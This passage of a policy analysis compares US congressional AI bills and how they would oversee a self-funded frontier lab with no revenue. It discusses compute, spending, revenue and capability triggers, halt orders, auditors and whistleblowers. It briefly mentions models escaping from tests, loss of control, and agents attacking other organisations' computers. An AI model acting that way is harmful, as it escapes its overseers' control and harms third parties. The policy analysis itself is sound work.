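This trigger misses a lab with an unusually efficient method, and it will miss more labs as methods improve. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, below the threshold. Officials could keep up by lowering the threshold, but the FRONTIER Act would only let them raise it. The bill would have them consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when they review the threshold, even though such advances are mostly a reason to lower it.

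#### Research spending

A lab's spending is a better sign of its ambitions than its revenue, and auditors know how to check spending. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI over the previous 36 months. The lower of its two spending thresholds is $1 billion, an average of about $28 million a month. A lab with SSI's funding could easily reach that threshold.

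But spending tests measure only past spending. A new lab that raised $2 billion in January could begin a very large training run in March, long before it had spent $1 billion. A small team with a cheap breakthrough might never reach the limit. The test could also undercount the spending of a lab that got its chips on generous terms from an investor.

#### Measured capability

A law could instead impose duties when a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack without help. This approach addresses legislators' worries most directly, and it applies no matter how little the model cost to train. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report a dangerous capability within seven days of discovering it, and the Commerce Department would decide which models the law covered.

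But this trigger would miss a careless lab that didn't test its models, which may be the most dangerous kind. Congress would also have to require testing and specify what triggers that requirement.

Officials would also need reliable measurements. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. The bill's sponsors were responding to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The bill would mostly produce information about trends, which Congress could later use to define a capability trigger.

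#### Rules for companies instead of models

In 2025 Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying the rules to the company instead of the model. They argued that many of the risks depend on how a company behaves, including how it protects its model weights and uses its models internally. They suggested choosing which companies to cover by how much they spend on AI research.

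Their approach suits a secretive lab. A covered lab would stay covered between training runs, even if all its models were slightly below the compute threshold. The rules would also apply to combinations of models, which matters if a lab has several working together. The approach would miss a lab that spends little, or a partnership of independent companies that each do part of the work. Most laws treat companies under common control as one, but that wouldn't cover partners with different owners.

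For self-funded labs, the most useful trigger would probably combine these. A lab would have to register once it started a training run above 10^26 operations or spent $1 billion on general-purpose AI over three years, and it would have further duties if its models proved dangerous. A tiny lab with a brilliant idea could still stay below both thresholds. Congress could cover it only with a capability rule that applied to everyone, and officials would have to trust such a lab to report itself.

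### What the FRONTIER Act would do about a lab without revenue

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. They took its core from a much longer discussion draft they had released seven weeks earlier.

The bill's basic duties would begin before release. A lab would become a frontier developer once it started training a model above the threshold, and from then on would have to report any critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. The bill defines an incident more broadly than California does, so a lab would have to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, even if nobody was hurt. A frontier developer could also owe up to $1 million a day for each violation, whereas SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers.

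A lab might argue that the bill doesn't cover its model because the lab uses it only in its own office, and the bill covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". Courts read "commerce" broadly, so this argument would probably fail, especially for a company with an office abroad.

#### The revenue test again

The bill would do much less about routine oversight of such a lab. Most of its regular duties apply only to a large frontier developer, which must have had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. A large developer has to:

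- register with the Commerce Department and name anyone who owns at least 5% of it, if it is privately held;
- publish and follow a safety framework that covers its decisions to use models internally;
- hire an independent auditor every year;
- send a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

A lab with no revenue would have none of these duties, even if it spent $5 billion a year.

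The June draft set the test for a large developer at $500 million in revenue in one year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors later lowered the revenue test considerably and added a spending test. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said that tying coverage to substantial investment in AI research would spare smaller innovators, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. That is a good reason to have a spending test, but it doesn't explain why a lab that meets it should also have to meet a revenue test.

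Congress could close the gap by requiring either test instead of both. This wouldn't burden ordinary software companies, because the bill applies the tests only to developers that have passed the compute threshold.

Like SB 53, the bill doesn't define gross revenue, so officials could make the same weak argument for counting interest. A lab with $3 billion in the bank at 4% would earn $50 million in five months.

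#### A power to halt without much to go on

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this power covers every frontier developer, including those without revenue. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Anyone who broke an order could owe up to $10 million a day.

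This bill's safeguards are much better than those in the Fable case, where Anthropic received a private letter with no details of the security concern. The Secretary would have to explain each order, state the conditions for lifting it and send a copy to Congress. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could challenge the order in court.

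The Secretary needs evidence to act. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue, would have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation. It would report on them at least every six months and would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary to an imminent catastrophic risk. No such organisation would report on SSI. The Secretary could shut down one of SSI's frontier models, but would usually have to learn of the danger from the company itself or from someone who worked there.

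The bill's confidential reporting channel is open to the public, so an employee could use it, but the bill wouldn't protect that employee from dismissal. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, praised the whistleblower section of the June draft, which covered the whole industry and gave employees rights they couldn't sign away. The sponsors left out the entire section in July.

#### What the bill would take away

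The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office says the provision targets laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. If it displaces them, SSI could escape a duty it might now have under California law, which forbids frontier developers to mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would ban false statements only in the reports that developers publish when they deploy a model. California's protection for safety staff might survive, because Trahan's office doesn't list whistleblowing among the subjects on which the bill would restrict the states.

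### How the other bills compare

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would give the Department of Energy broader access than the FRONTIER Act would give Commerce. Any developer of advanced AI would have to hand over its code, training data and model weights on request, even if it had released nothing.

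Kwon and Casper found two weaknesses in this. The bill bars developers who haven't cooperated from deploying a system, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. If a lab never gives outsiders access, the department has nothing to block, so in their reading enforcement begins only at release. The department would also have to know which labs to ask, so an unregistered lab could ignore the bill for years unless an employee reported it.

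The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November 2026. They want safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said companies should show they have done their homework before their systems go into wide use. That could mean checks before release, but the checks might not cover a lab that never planned wide use, depending on how the sponsors write the definitions.

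Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. His announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes it as oversight of the most advanced AI development. In September, his *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had praised putting independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks, and called for a law requiring this of all companies. This is the most promising idea for a lab like SSI because monitors on site wouldn't have to wait for a launch. However, the Pentagon's resident auditors at the A-12 plants also worked on site, and they skipped essential checks.

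Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect people who work for AI companies when they report security weaknesses or serious dangers to public safety, including dangers that arise during development. It has no compute or revenue threshold and isn't limited to safety staff, so it would cover everyone at SSI. But it wouldn't give officials any new power to act on those reports.

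| Element | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act (as announced) | MONITOR Act (as announced) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do duties begin before release? | Yes, once training starts | Unclear | Apparently, since it concerns development | Yes, but enforcement begins at release | Yes |
| Trigger independent of sales and release | For incident reports and halt orders only | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
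| Registration | Large developers | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| Reports on unreleased models | Incidents from all, regular summaries from large developers | Incidents, but coverage unclear | Perhaps, through monitors | On request | No |
| Right to inspect | Private auditors at large developers, licensed verifiers at the largest | Outside checks, but powers unclear | Perhaps, through monitors | Code, data and weights on request | No |
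| Power to order a halt | Yes, including internal use | Yes, in emergencies | Unclear | Can only block release | No |
| Protected route for employees | A channel but no protection | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act is the best starting point for a law on self-funded labs because its halt power already covers them. With the Whistleblower Protection Act added and the revenue test removed, it would have most of the six elements. The main thing still missing would be an inspector who works for the government.

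### Prospects after the elections

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses, but the bills will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

All five bills are short of time. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer are still asking experts for comments, and Schiff introduced his bill with a month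 left.

The biggest dispute is over state laws. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn a floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a different bill in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, by contrast, promise to let states go further.

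Many Democrats dislike overriding state laws, so the new majority may prefer something closer to the SAFE AI Act. The White House has mostly relied on voluntary promises, and Trump might demand a single national standard in return for his signature. Any law that passes will probably be a compromise that combines several of these bills. The details that matter most for self-funded labs, such as whether a developer needs revenue to count as large, may get little attention because few negotiators will have such a lab in mind.

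### Objections to mandatory oversight

#### It would cost small labs too much

Unlike big companies, a lab with 50 employees has no compliance department. This is a strong objection to rules that cover every start-up, but a much weaker one if the rules begin at $1 billion of spending. Suppose audits and paperwork cost a lab $5 million a year. That would cripple a company with $10 million in the bank, but is only about 1.5% of what a lab at the spending threshold would spend in a year.

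The researchers' time may matter more than the money. If three researchers at SSI each spent one month per quarter answering questions, the lab would lose the equivalent of one full-time researcher. Officials could reduce the burden by reading the lab's existing records and test results before asking for anything new.

#### Large companies would write the rules

Companies could use regulation to hold back competitors, or support a weak law to head off a stronger one. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, published by Politico in October 2026, is recent evidence of the second. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked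 AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were furious and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

The FRONTIER Act would do little to hold back new competitors, because its toughest duties would fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue. The greater risk is that AI companies will influence the organisations that check them. The bill would require auditors and verifiers to avoid conflicts of interest, and the GAO would report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent. These precautions are sensible, but the companies would still choose and pay their auditors and verifiers.

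#### Secrets would leak

Everyone who sees a lab's research could leak it. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to restrict the reports it receives to staff with a specific need to know. But any state attorney general could request them too, so dozens of offices might end up with descriptions of a lab's security failures.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill carries a greater risk because the Department of Energy could ask for the model weights. The department has much experience handling secrets, but a second copy of the weights would give thieves a second target, a risk that testing the model at the lab avoids.

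Strict secrecy can also make inspections worse. The FRONTIER Act would let developers stop auditors from taking notes or removing documents. Under a similar rule on the A-12 program, a set of the overseers' notes disappeared at the contractor's plant. Congress could let inspectors keep their notes at the lab in a safe that only the government can open.

#### Officials lack the skill to judge

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises what is probably the most serious practical objection. The bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write rules for safety frameworks, for verifiers and for deciding when a modified model needs a new assessment. Developers' fees would cover only the cost of registration. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill doesn't mention a Senate vote, so senators might not get to question the candidate.

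Under the bill, licensed outside experts would judge whether a company's safety framework was adequate, and Congress would not fix technical standards in law. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, sees an advantage in this approach because the experts could update their methods faster than Congress can amend a statute. But the bill requires these experts only at the largest developers, so officials would have to oversee a lab like SSI without them.

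Officials could start with simpler questions that don't require them to judge the quality of SSI's research, such as whether the weights are secure, what the model can control and whether it has ever escaped from a test. CAISI's staff already test unreleased models for companies that volunteer, so Congress could give them a larger budget and the right to test at labs that don't.

#### It is too early to regulate

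Legislators often misjudge a new technology. The draft statute *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) proposed a three-year national learning period to avoid a patchwork of precautionary AI regulations. The history of recombinant DNA gives this view some support, since the epidemics people feared in the 1970s never came.

But officials can't learn much about unreleased models if labs don't have to tell them anything. Ball's own draft combined the learning period with transparency rules for frontier AI. Kwon and Casper note that drug companies must send the FDA detailed trial plans before they start testing, when the risks are least understood. And the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing in 2026 have already done some harm by attacking other organisations' computers.

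The objection is stronger against a power to halt research than against registration and reports, because a mistaken halt could delay a lab's work by months, while an unnecessary report would take a few days. Congress could therefore make registration and reporting permanent and let the halt power expire after five years unless Congress renews it.
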